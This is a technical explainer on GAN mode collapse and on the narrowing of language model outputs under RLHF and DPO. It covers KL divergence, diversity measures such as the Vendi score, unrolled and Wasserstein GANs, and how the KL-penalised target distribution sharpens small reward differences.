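# GAN mode collapse and the loss of output diversity in language models trained on human preferences

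## The two kinds of narrowing and how they are measured

Mode collapse occurs when a generative model, a system that produces new images, text or other data, produces only a few of the kinds of output it should. Researchers first described it in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two neural networks against each other. A GAN trained on photographs of a hundred dog breeds may end up drawing the same two or three dogs. Since 2022, many people have used the same term for a change in language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model trained only to continue web text gives widely varying answers to an open question, but its answers become much more alike after its developers train it on human preferences.

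Here, *mode collapse* means a GAN's failure to cover the modes of its training data, and *diversity loss* means the narrowing of a language model's outputs after post-training, whatever the cause. A *mode* is a distinct kind of output that has non-negligible probability in the target distribution. In a set of handwritten digits, for instance, each of the ten digits is a mode. If mode collapse and diversity loss have the same cause, remedies from a decade of GAN research might carry over to language models, including updating the judging network throughout training. If they don't, the same remedies could do nothing or make the narrowing worse.

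### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced GANs as a game between two networks. The generator G takes random noise z and turns it into a sample G(z), say an image. The discriminator D takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the training data and not from the generator. Both networks train on one objective and pull it in opposite directions:

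min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average runs over real data x and the second over noise z. The discriminator raises the total by assigning real samples a high probability and generated samples a low one. The generator affects only the second term, which it lowers by producing samples that the discriminator assigns a high probability. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.

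"Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) proves that, with networks of unlimited capacity and perfect optimisation, the game between generator and discriminator has a single solution. The generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere because it cannot tell real samples from generated ones. This solution includes every mode in the right proportion, so mode collapse means that training did not reach it. The paper also warns that if the generator trains too long without an update to the discriminator, it may map too many noise values to the same output, which the paper calls "the Helvetica scenario".

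### Training on human preferences

A language model begins as a *base model*, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. Developers then put it through post-training. In its classic form this has three steps:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** The model trains to imitate example answers, which come from people or from another model.
2. **Reward modelling.** People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give each single answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The usual recipe sets the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%.
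3. **Reinforcement learning (RL).** The language model, now called the *policy* and written π, produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Steps 2 and 3 together go by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Left to itself, the third step would push the policy towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate, so developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from a *reference model*, commonly the SFT model. The policy then maximises

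E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π || π_ref)

where KL is a measure of difference between distributions, defined below, and the penalty strength β sets how much drift costs. With a small β the reward dominates.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution, which implies that any given policy is optimal for the reward β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), up to a constant for each prompt. DPO substitutes this expression for the reward score in step 2 and fits it to the human comparisons.

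Current pipelines don't always follow this recipe. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) study Olmo 3, a model family whose developers released the weights, the data and the checkpoints after each stage. Its main versions go through SFT, then DPO, then an RL stage that rewards verifiable results and has no KL penalty. A loss of diversity in such a model could come from the example answers, the preferences or the verifiable rewards, and comparing the finished chatbot with its base model can't show which.

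### Entropy and the two directions of KL

The entropy of a distribution p is −Σ p log p, summed over all possible outputs. It is zero when one output has all the probability and largest when every output is equally likely. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of log 4, about 1.39. If one answer has 97% of the probability and the other three have 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.17. The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret because it can be read as an effective number of answers, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.18 in the second.

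Entropy describes one distribution. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two:

KL(p || q) = Σ p log(p / q)

It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and it changes when p and q swap places. *Forward KL* is KL(target || policy), and *reverse KL* is KL(policy || target). Suppose the target answer to "name a pet" is "cat" 49% of the time, "dog" 49% and gibberish 2%, and consider two imperfect policies:

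| | Cat | Dog | Gibberish | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow policy | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Broad policy | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.60 | 1.27 |

Forward KL favours the broad policy. It averages over the target's outputs, so the narrow policy's near-total lack of dogs adds a large term, 0.49 × log(0.49/0.01), or 1.91. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own outputs, so the missing dogs barely affect the sum, while the broad policy's gibberish adds 0.50 × log(0.50/0.02), or 1.61. This is why forward KL is commonly said to penalise missing modes and reverse KL to penalise bad samples.

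Forward and reverse KL both reach zero only when the policy matches the target, so reverse KL does not inherently favor narrow policies. The direction of the KL matters when the policy can't match the target, or when training stops before it does.

Post-training uses both directions of KL. Training a model to imitate example answers, as in SFT, amounts to minimising forward KL from the examples to the model. The KL penalty in RLHF puts the policy first, like reverse KL, but measures distance from the reference model. This penalty protects diversity fairly weakly. If a policy drops answers that make up half of the reference model's probability and keeps the rest in their old proportions, the KL is only log 2, about 0.69. With the order reversed, it would be infinite.

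### Measuring diversity

Diversity can shrink among many answers to one prompt (*per-prompt* diversity) or among answers to different prompts (*across-prompt* diversity). A model that ends every story in a wedding, whatever the opening, has narrowed across prompts, even if the stories it writes from one opening have different plots. Karouzos and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues, who found that RLHF reduces both kinds of diversity.

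The oldest measure in GAN research is a count of modes. In toy experiments, the researcher builds the data from, say, eight separate clusters of points and checks how many the generator's samples reach. For real images, *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) describes a version that runs a classifier over the generated samples and counts the distinct labels. Both versions require knowing the modes beforehand, which is rarely possible for open-ended text. The count also doesn't measure how probability is distributed among the modes or how much variety there is within each one. Friedman and Dieng found that GANs that capture every mode of a labelled data set can still be less diverse than the data.

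For text, the simplest measure is n-gram diversity, the number of distinct runs of n words divided by the total number of runs. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so Karouzos and colleagues use a variant that divides by the count expected from a uniform draw. Both versions measure only wording. "Pesticides kill bees" and "insecticides destroy honeybee colonies" make nearly the same claim but get a perfect diversity score because they share no words. Measuring post-trained models with n-grams alone can therefore hide a loss of variety in meaning. On a creative-writing task, the n-gram score rose from 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 for its reasoning version, while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

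That second measure, the mean embedding distance, uses a sentence encoder to turn each answer into a vector and averages the cosine distance over all pairs of answers. A score of 0 means that all the vectors point in the same direction. The measure can detect that two answers are paraphrases, within the limits of the encoder. It can also miss disagreement, since two answers that take opposite sides of a question may use much the same language. Karouzos and colleagues therefore add a classifier that judges whether one answer entails or contradicts another. On a set of prompts about contested values, the reasoning model's answers had become similar in embedding space but still contradicted each other on balance. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected a real range of opinions or incoherence.

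Averages over pairs have a weakness of their own, which Friedman and Dieng point out: they flatten as diversity grows. Two equally common and wholly dissimilar kinds of answer have an average distance of 0.5, four kinds 0.75, eight kinds 0.875. The step from four to eight barely registers. Their alternative, the Vendi score, counts the effective number of different outputs. It starts from a table K of similarities between all n samples, with 1 on the diagonal, takes the eigenvalues λ of K/n, and computes

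Vendi = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

This score is also the exponential of an entropy. When samples are identical within groups and wholly dissimilar between them, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the samples. The score ranges from 1, when all samples are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common, and it doubles when the number of equally sized groups doubles.

The Vendi score also reflects structure that average pairwise dissimilarity misses. In Friedman and Dieng's toy setting, the items are coloured shapes, and two items have similarity 1 if they share both colour and shape, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 otherwise. One sample is half red circles and half blue squares, and another has equal parts red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares. The average dissimilarity is 0.5 in both, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first and about 2.83 for the second.

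The Vendi score has blind spots too:

- **Rare outputs.** Fifteen identical answers and one completely different one score only about 1.26. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the score with an order q and recommends values between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because low orders give rare items more weight. At q = 0.1 the same sixteen answers score about 1.86. Anyone who cares about minority answers should probably look at the low orders.
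- **Quality.** Sixteen different wrong answers look admirably diverse. Friedman and Dieng say that the score needs a quality measure beside it. Where answers are checkable, Karouzos and colleagues compute diversity twice, once over all sixteen answers to a prompt and once over the correct ones.
- **The similarity function.** For text this is usually the same sentence encoder as before, with the same faults.

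The Vendi score also needs no reference data, but it measures only how varied the outputs are, so a model could swap one set of modes for another and keep the same score. Mode collapse in the strict sense is a failure to cover a known target, the training data. A language model after preference training has no such data set to cover, so researchers mostly compare it with its own base model. The base model is a questionable standard because some of its variety consists of mistakes.

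### How the term reached language models

"Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", published by the AI safety company Conjecture and on the forum LessWrong on 8 November 2022, compared davinci, OpenAI's original GPT-3 model, with text-davinci-002, a version tuned to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", the tuned model gave nearly the same reply each time, often with more than 99% probability on the next token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 heavily favoured 97. Making the sampling more random did not restore the variety, and at high settings the text became incoherent. The post took the name "mode collapse" from the GAN problem because the outputs looked similar, but it did not compare the two training processes.

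*Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, so the original title had to change. A commenter there, citing OpenAI's description of its models, explained that the company had fine-tuned it on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had given 7 out of 7. The best-known example of "RLHF mode collapse" was thus a case of supervised fine-tuning. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly, since the top-rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models, some of which may have been trained with RLHF.

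A reply post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The spike at 97 was gone, and the models' entropy followed no clear order across a handful of random-number prompts. The reply suggested that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model's entropy near that of its base. Commenters were not convinced. One had spent hours on Japanese verse with both models and found text-davinci-003 much narrower. He argued that next-token entropy is the wrong measure because a model can have many options at every word and still always reach the same ending. His example was an OpenAI model, over-trained to produce positive text, whose stories always arrived at a wedding party. He proposed comparing embeddings of whole answers. The poster had already tried that and given up after getting large distances between plainly similar answers.

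The evidence came from a few prompts on one company's models, and outsiders had to piece together the training details, so it could not settle whether RLHF narrows output more than fine-tuning does. The objection about next-token entropy is stronger, and Karouzos and colleagues, among others, now measure whole answers. The name "mode collapse" has remained in use despite these objections. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a topic page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, applies it to the loss of variety after either RLHF or instruction-tuning. The symptoms it lists include chatbots that steer unrhymed poems back into rhyme and models that can't produce random numbers.

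## How a generator loses modes when trained against a discriminator

The GAN objective's only solution is the data distribution, so mode collapse must arise somewhere between the objective and the trained network. Researchers have attributed it to the order in which the two networks respond to each other, the loss function and the limited size of the discriminator. Most of this work dates from 2014 to 2018.

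### Why ideal play covers every mode

Write p_data(x) for the probability density of real data at a point x, and p_gen(x) for the generator's density there. If the generator stays fixed, each point x contributes

p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_gen(x) · log(1 − D(x))

to the GAN objective. Suppose the discriminator can take any value at each point, independently of its values elsewhere. Then we can maximise each contribution separately. Setting the derivative p_data/D − p_gen/(1 − D) to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

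D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2016) treats the discriminator's estimate of this density ratio as the central approximation in a GAN. The derivation assumes that both densities are non-zero everywhere. Without this assumption, training would never visit some points, and the discriminator's values there would be arbitrary.

Substituting D* into the objective leaves a quantity that depends only on the generator. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) sets out the algebra, which ends in

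2 · JS(p_data || p_gen) − 2 log 2

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from p_data and from p_gen to their mixture, m = (p_data + p_gen)/2. It is zero when p_data and p_gen are identical and positive otherwise, so the generator does best when p_gen = p_data. At that point, D* is 1/2 everywhere.

Suppose half of the real images show cats and half show dogs, but the generator draws cats 90% of the time. The optimal discriminator outputs 0.5/1.4, about 0.36, for a cat and 0.5/0.6, about 0.83, for a dog. Because dogs score higher, the generator can lower its loss by drawing more of them, until it draws cats and dogs equally often.

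The proof assumes that the discriminator is always optimal and that updates act directly on the distributions. Real training instead updates the parameters of two neural networks, where the convexity the proof relies on doesn't hold. When Goodfellow wrote his tutorial, he knew of no theoretical argument that GAN training should or shouldn't converge in practice.

### Swapping the order of min and max

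The objective puts the minimum over the generator G outside the maximum over the discriminator D, so each candidate generator is judged against a discriminator that has fully adapted to it. Goodfellow attributes mode collapse to training often behaving as if the order were reversed, with the generator adapting fully to each fixed discriminator.

With D fixed, the generator minimises the average of log(1 − D(x)) over its own samples, and that average is lowest when every sample is at the single point with the highest D. In the cat and dog example, the best response to scores of 0.36 for cats and 0.83 for dogs is to draw only dogs. An optimal discriminator retrained against that generator outputs 1 for cats and 0.33 for dogs, so the generator's best response is then to draw only cats. If each side makes its best response every time, the generator alternates forever between drawing only cats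 and drawing only dogs.

With networks of unlimited capacity, the objective has the same value, −2 log 2, in either order of minimization and maximization, but the swapped order no longer requires the generator to match the data distribution. The best discriminator in the swapped game outputs 1/2 everywhere, and every generator does equally well against it, including one that always produces the same image.

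In practice, GAN training updates both networks in small gradient steps, either together or in turn. Goodfellow points out that this procedure doesn't clearly favour min-max or max-min. Researchers hope it will behave like min-max, he writes, but "it often behaves like max min". He adds that complete collapse to one output is rare, but partial collapse is common. For example, a generator may produce many images that share a colour scheme or show the same dog from different angles.

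He illustrates the failure to settle with a game that has no modes. One player controls a number x and tries to lower xy, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If both players follow their gradients continuously, the pair (x, y) circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. If they instead take simultaneous steps of a finite size η, the pair moves away from the equilibrium, because each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η².

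### Eight clusters on a ring

Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, ran the experiment that most people now associate with mode collapse. Their data came from eight Gaussian clusters, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 2. The generator had two hidden layers of 128 units and the discriminator had one. With standard training, the generator put nearly all its output on one cluster at a time and kept moving around the ring without ever spreading out. *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) reports the same behavior on a ring of six clusters.

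Goodfellow's account predicts this. The generator moves its output to where the discriminator's score is highest, the discriminator lowers the score there, and another cluster becomes the best target.

Metz and colleagues proposed *unrolling*, a remedy that changes what the generator optimises. Before each generator update, the algorithm simulates K further training steps of the discriminator. It computes the generator's loss against this simulated discriminator and differentiates through the K steps. The real discriminator still takes its usual single step. K = 0 gives standard GAN training, and as K grows, the generator's objective approaches the true min-max objective.

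The resulting gradient has two parts. One treats the simulated discriminator as fixed, and using it alone is equivalent to giving the discriminator K extra updates per generator step. The other accounts for how the discriminator would respond to a change in the generator. If the generator concentrated its samples on one point, the simulated discriminator would lower its score there, which would raise the generator's loss.

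With ten unrolling steps, the same small generator quickly covered all eight clusters. The paper's appendix reports that training became stable at three unrolling steps with or without the second part of the gradient, the anticipation term. The researchers suspected that the discriminator was almost optimal at every step because the problem was so easy. To test this, they let the generator take five steps for each discriminator step, so that the discriminator lagged behind. Training then needed five unrolling steps with the anticipation term and ten without it. So the term helps when the discriminator is out of date, but a generator that faces a nearly optimal discriminator can apparently manage without it, at least on this ring.

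Metz and colleagues also tried scoring the generator with a group of five past discriminators, and varied how often they replaced the members. Training became less stable as the delay between replacements grew. They hypothesise that a discriminator's estimates are accurate only in the regions where it trained, so a generator facing an old discriminator can move its output to regions where the scores are wrong.

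They then turned to a data set with 1,000 modes, made by stacking three handwritten digits in the three colour channels of one image. They drew 25,600 samples from each trained generator and counted how many of the 1,000 combinations appeared:

| Unrolling steps | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| Discriminator half of the generator's size | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

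The standard errors are large (141 modes for the count of 628), so the dip at one step may be noise. The researchers had to shrink their networks to see these differences, because reasonably sized models covered all 1,000 modes without unrolling. Discriminator size mattered at least as much as unrolling.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, samples from the different versions looked equally good and varied. But the researchers found a difference when they searched each generator's inputs for the closest match to individual training images. The version with ten unrolling steps gave the best match for 61% of the images, compared with 0.63% for the standard GAN.

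Unrolling slows training because the computation per step grows linearly with K. *VEEGAN* (2017), which compares several GAN variants on a similar ring, reports that the unrolled GAN ran a few orders of magnitude slower than the rest. With five unrolling steps it reached 7.6 of the eight clusters on average, but only about 36% of its samples were of good quality. The plain GAN scored 99.3% on quality with every sample in one cluster, so ranking by quality alone would have placed the collapsed generator far above the unrolled one.

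### The reverse-KL account

A competing explanation is that the loss function causes mode collapse. The original generator loss, log(1 − D(G(z))), is almost flat when the discriminator confidently identifies a sample as generated, so the generator gets almost no gradient. The usual fix is to minimise −log D(G(z)) instead, which is steep in that situation. Goodfellow writes that the only reason for the change was to give a losing generator a strong gradient, but it also changes what the generator minimises.

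Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, worked out how. The new loss splits into two parts:

−log D = −log(D / (1 − D)) − log(1 − D)

At the optimal discriminator, D/(1 − D) equals p_data/p_gen, so the first part averages to KL(p_gen || p_data), the reverse KL. The second part is the original loss with its sign flipped. With the discriminator held fixed, the generator's gradient is therefore the gradient of

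KL(p_gen || p_data) − 2 · JS(p_gen || p_data)

Arjovsky and Bottou conclude that this formula explains why GANs produce good-looking samples but drop many modes, since reverse KL penalises bad samples far more than missing modes. They also say that the minus sign on the JS term looks like a fault, because it pushes the two distributions apart.

The sum is less strange than it looks, because it simplifies to 2 · KL(m || p_data), where m is again the equal mixture of data and generator. This is never negative, and it is zero only when the generator matches the data. It does tilt heavily towards narrow generators. Take the pet example from the previous section, where the target is 49% cat, 49% dog and 2% gibberish:

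| | Narrow generator (98% cat, 1% dog, 1% gibberish) | Broad generator (25% cat, 25% dog, 50% gibberish) |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss, 2 · JS | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| −log D loss, KL − 2 · JS | 0.25 | 0.92 |

The original loss is nearly indifferent between the two, while the −log D loss makes the broad generator almost four times as costly.

*Implicit Manifold Learning on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) finds a related skew in the gradients. Among points the generator rarely produces, the −log D loss gives less weight to those that are more common in the data, while the original loss gives them more.

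The idea that reverse KL suits image generation is older than this result. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) proposes it as a better objective than forward KL for perceptual quality. Later papers repeat the connection, including *New Losses for Generative Adversarial Learning* (2018), which describes −log D as closer to reverse KL than to JS. Papers disagree, however, about which divergence causes mode collapse. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022), a survey, attributes both mode collapse and vanishing gradients to the original min-max loss, which −log D replaced. *GAN* (2024) also faults that earlier loss, tracing collapse to the JS divergence, whose gradient vanishes when generated and real data don't overlap.

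Goodfellow had already argued against explanations of this kind in his tutorial. He had once believed that the JS divergence explained why GAN images were sharp, and gave two reasons for changing his mind:

- It is possible to train GANs with losses that approximate forward KL, which should penalise missing modes severely. They still pick a small number of modes.
- Reverse KL prefers as many modes as the model can represent. It drops modes only when the model is too limited to cover them, as when a single bell curve has to fit data with two humps. GANs often produce far fewer modes than their networks could.

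He concluded that a defect in the training procedure causes collapse, whatever divergence the loss approximates.

The ring experiment supports him on both points. The generator could represent all eight clusters, since it did so with unrolling. According to the appendix, Metz and colleagues trained it on the original loss, log(1 − D(G(z))), to which the reverse-KL result doesn't apply. Without unrolling, it still moved from cluster to cluster. Vanishing gradients don't explain this movement either, because a generator without a gradient would stay where it was.

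Arjovsky and Bottou's reverse-KL formula assumes that the real and generated distributions have densities and overlap. But most of their paper argues that real and generated images lie on thin surfaces in the space of all possible images and barely overlap, in which case both KL divergences are infinite. In that situation, they show that the −log D gradient is pure noise with infinite variance, under an idealised model of the discriminator's errors.

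The reverse-KL account probably partly explains the behaviour of GANs that are too small for their data, and how weakly training pulls a generator back towards a lost mode. But the generator learns only from the discriminator's scores and slopes at its own samples, never directly from the data. Once it stops producing dogs, it can return to them only if the scores near its cats happen to rise in the direction of dogs. This holds for every GAN loss, and might be part of why switching to forward KL didn't help.

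### Finding collapse in image GANs

Both explanations so far assume that a GAN would cover the data if training reached an equilibrium. A 2017 theoretical analysis by Arora and colleagues cast doubt on that. If the discriminator has n parameters, the training objective can be within ε of its optimum even though the generator produces only about (n log n)/ε² different images. A discriminator of limited size can't distinguish such a generator from one with the full variety of the data, so training doesn't push the generator to produce more variety.

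This left open whether real GANs end up in such a state. You can't count modes in photographs as you can on a ring, and nobody can look through hundreds of thousands of images for repeats. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) avoided this problem by using the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, the chance that two share one of the 365 possible birthdays is above 50%. In general, a sample of about √N items from N equally likely ones will probably contain a duplicate. So if samples of size s usually contain a duplicate, the generator probably has no more than about s² distinct outputs.

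They drew a batch of images from a trained GAN, used an automatic similarity measure to pick the 20 closest pairs, and looked at those pairs for near-duplicates. On CelebA, a data set of just over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, they found:

- DCGAN, a standard image GAN of the time, had duplicates in at least half of all batches of about 400 faces. That suggests fewer than 160,000 distinct faces, below the size of the training set.
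- ALI, a variant that also trains a network to map images back to noise, needed batches of about 1,000. That suggests around a million faces, some five times the training set.

A million is a small number of faces, given how much people vary in hair, expression, pose, lighting and much else. According to the paper, most of us know several thousand people but no doubles except twins.

A Stacked GAN, the best model on CIFAR-10 by a common quality score, was tested one class at a time. Half of all batches of 50 cars or 50 frogs contained duplicates, which suggests the generator could produce about 2,500 distinct images of each, while the data set has 6,000 images of each class. Batches of aeroplanes, birds, deer or ships had to reach 500 images before half of them contained duplicates. The duplicates didn't resemble their nearest training images, so the generator was not simply copying its training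 data.

The theory predicts that larger discriminators allow more variety. Arora and Zhang trained otherwise identical DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes. The estimated number of distinct faces grew nearly in proportion to discriminator size, then levelled off. Arora and Zhang call this a crude first test. In the digit experiment by Metz and colleagues, the generator also covered many more modes when the discriminator was larger. Together, the two results are decent evidence that discriminator capacity matters.

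The test is rough. It depends on human judgement of what counts as a duplicate, and it doesn't work on blurry images. A generator that gives 10% of its probability to one image and spreads the rest over millions would fail the test, although the authors reasonably regard that as a defect too. The estimates aren't very stable either. Arora, Risteski and Zhang published a later version of the work as *Do GANs learn the distribution?*. A 2018 review of it, *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, gives figures of 640,000 and 1 million, so the lower estimate seems to have quadrupled between versions.

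The size limit does not make collapse inevitable. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai et al., 2018) shows that a GAN can in principle learn the distribution from a manageable number of samples if its discriminator is designed to distinguish the particular distributions that its generator can produce. Other methods, including minibatch discrimination and PacGAN, give the discriminator several samples at once.

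### What the Wasserstein loss was meant to fix

With the standard losses, training the discriminator to its optimum before every generator step gives the generator vanishing or noisy gradients. This makes it a poor remedy for collapse, even if collapse comes from the generator adapting to an outdated discriminator. Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze it, and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch. The new discriminator reached perfect accuracy, sometimes in under 50 iterations. Under the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 iterations. Under the alternative −log D loss, the gradient grew and became noisy, and updates that used it made the samples much worse. Developers therefore had to train the discriminator enough to guide the generator, but not so much that its gradients became useless.

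*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaced the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence with the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. This is the least total work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. In the paper's example, the real data lie on a vertical line in the plane, and the generator produces a parallel line at horizontal distance θ. The JS divergence is log 2 for every θ except 0, so its gradient is zero whenever the lines are apart and can't show the generator which way to move. The Wasserstein distance is |θ|, which falls steadily as the lines approach.

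In practice a network called the critic takes the discriminator's place. It gives each sample a score f(x) of any size, and trains to maximise

E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]

subject to a limit on how fast f can change from one input to a nearby one. The generator trains to raise the critic's score for its samples. Arjovsky and colleagues enforce the limit by clipping every weight of the critic to the range from −0.01 to 0.01, which they themselves call a "clearly terrible way" to do it. The critic takes five steps for each generator step.

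*Wasserstein GAN* follows Goodfellow in explaining mode collapse: the best generator against a fixed discriminator puts all its output on the highest-scoring points. The paper argues that its method should prevent this because a critic can train to its optimum and still give useful gradients, so the generator need never face an outdated one. This protection depends on the critic keeping up with the generator, because the best generator against a fixed critic still produces only the highest-scoring output.

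The experiments used photographs of bedrooms at 64 × 64 pixels and three generator designs. The Wasserstein GAN produced reasonable images with all three, while the standard GAN failed with one and collapsed noticeably with another. Arjovsky and colleagues report no sign of mode collapse in any Wasserstein run, but they judged this by looking at samples, a method that had missed the differences Metz and colleagues later measured on CIFAR-10. The 2022 survey's claim that the Wasserstein GAN "solved" mode collapse goes further than this evidence. Wasserstein GAN training could also become unstable, for instance at high learning rates.

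### Accounts since 2024

Recent theory has added to these explanations without settling on one. *Parallelly Tempered Generative Adversarial Nets* (2024) derives a lower bound on the variance of the discriminator's gradients during training. The bound rises when the generator covers only some of the modes and the missing ones are far away. Partial collapse would then make the discriminator harder to train when its feedback matters most. The paper proposes also training on *tempered* versions of the data, in which the modes are less sharply separated.

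*The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) finds mode collapse in models trained without a discriminator. It studies continuous normalising flows, which turn noise into data by moving each point along a learned velocity field, and trains them on mixtures of Gaussians. Some models lost modes because training settled on low-rank weight matrices, which act along only a few directions. The collapsed models drew separate modes towards the same region. This result is for small models trained on synthetic data.

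## How a fixed reward sharpens the distribution a language model is trained towards

A GAN generator facing a frozen discriminator does best by producing only the highest-scoring output. In classic RLHF, the reward model stays frozen while the language model trains, so the language model would do the same if nothing constrained it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt with two answers, where 51% of raters prefer the first. An accurate reward model scores the first answer slightly higher, so a language model trained only to maximise its average score gives that answer every time, even though 49% of raters prefer the other.

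*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a counterweight to the pressure to collapse, which comes from maximising expected reward, so developers have to tune the penalty's strength carefully. The penalised objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate how much variety would remain at any given strength without training a model.

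### The target distribution

Take a single prompt and write r(y) for the reward of answer y. The policy π maximises

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Since r(y) is the same as β · log exp(r(y)/β), we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

−β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] )

This would be a KL divergence, multiplied by −β, if the quantity in square brackets summed to 1 over all answers. It doesn't, so we divide it by its sum, Z:

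π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(π || π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, so the objective rises only when the policy's KL divergence from π* falls, and it is highest when π = π*. So π* is the *target distribution*, the distribution that training would produce if it solved the objective exactly. DPO has the same target if its assumptions about human preferences hold.

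Korbak (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argues that fine-tuning a language model is best seen as approximating a target distribution fixed in advance. In Bayesian terms, the reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, take the same view and examine the target's shape under the settings developers use. If the target is narrow, better optimisation, more data and more compute will only bring the policy closer to it.

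To compare two answers, we don't need Z, which cancels out:

log(π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β

The first term on the right is how strongly the reference model already favoured y₁. The second is the reward gap divided by β.

### A 60/40 split among raters

Suppose a user asks what to do on Saturday afternoon, and the model has only two possible answers: go for a hike (A) or see a film (B). When shown both, 60% of raters prefer A. Under the usual recipe for reward models, known as the Bradley-Terry model, an accurate reward model must then have a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405, between the two scores. Putting this into the ratio formula gives

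odds of A in the target = odds of A in the reference × 1.5^(1/β)

The table shows A's share of the target distribution for several penalty strengths and three reference models. The figures are calculated from this formula, not measured on a trained model.

| β | Reference 50% A | Reference 80% A | Reference 20% A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 81% | 21% |
| 1 | 60% | 86% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 90% | 36% |
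| 0.1 | 98% | 99.6% | 94% |

If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β = 1, the target matches the raters' split, with odds of 1.5 to 1 for A. At β = 0.1, the odds rise to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and A gets 98% of the probability. The effective number of answers falls from 1.96 to 1.09, although the raters are as divided as before. *Reward sharpening* means that a small β turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability.

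β only has meaning relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Bradley-Terry rewards have a natural scale, on which β = 1 leaves the raters' odds alone. Developers often use much smaller values. GX-Chen and colleagues call β = 0.001 common, and calculate that a reward gap of 0.1 then makes the better answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other, if the reference model gives both the same probability. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.1 means that 52.5% of raters prefer one answer, which is barely a preference at all.

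One test of the formula used a toy policy that chose among 100 options, starting from equal probabilities and taking 3,000 gradient steps. With a low β, the policy collapsed onto the option with the highest reward. With a high β, it covered more of the good options, though still not perfectly, and it also chose bad ones more often. Raising β to protect variety therefore lowers quality.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same target and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model can give keeps a non-zero probability. The probabilities do stay above zero, but no user will ever see an answer that is 10^43 times less likely than its rival.

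### Where the reference model's preferences go

At β = 1, if the reference model gives A 80% of the time, the target gives it 86% of the time. If the reference model gives A only 20% of the time, the target gives it 27% of the time, so the answer most raters prefer is still the less common one. The target's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds, and in this example the reference model's odds are further from even.

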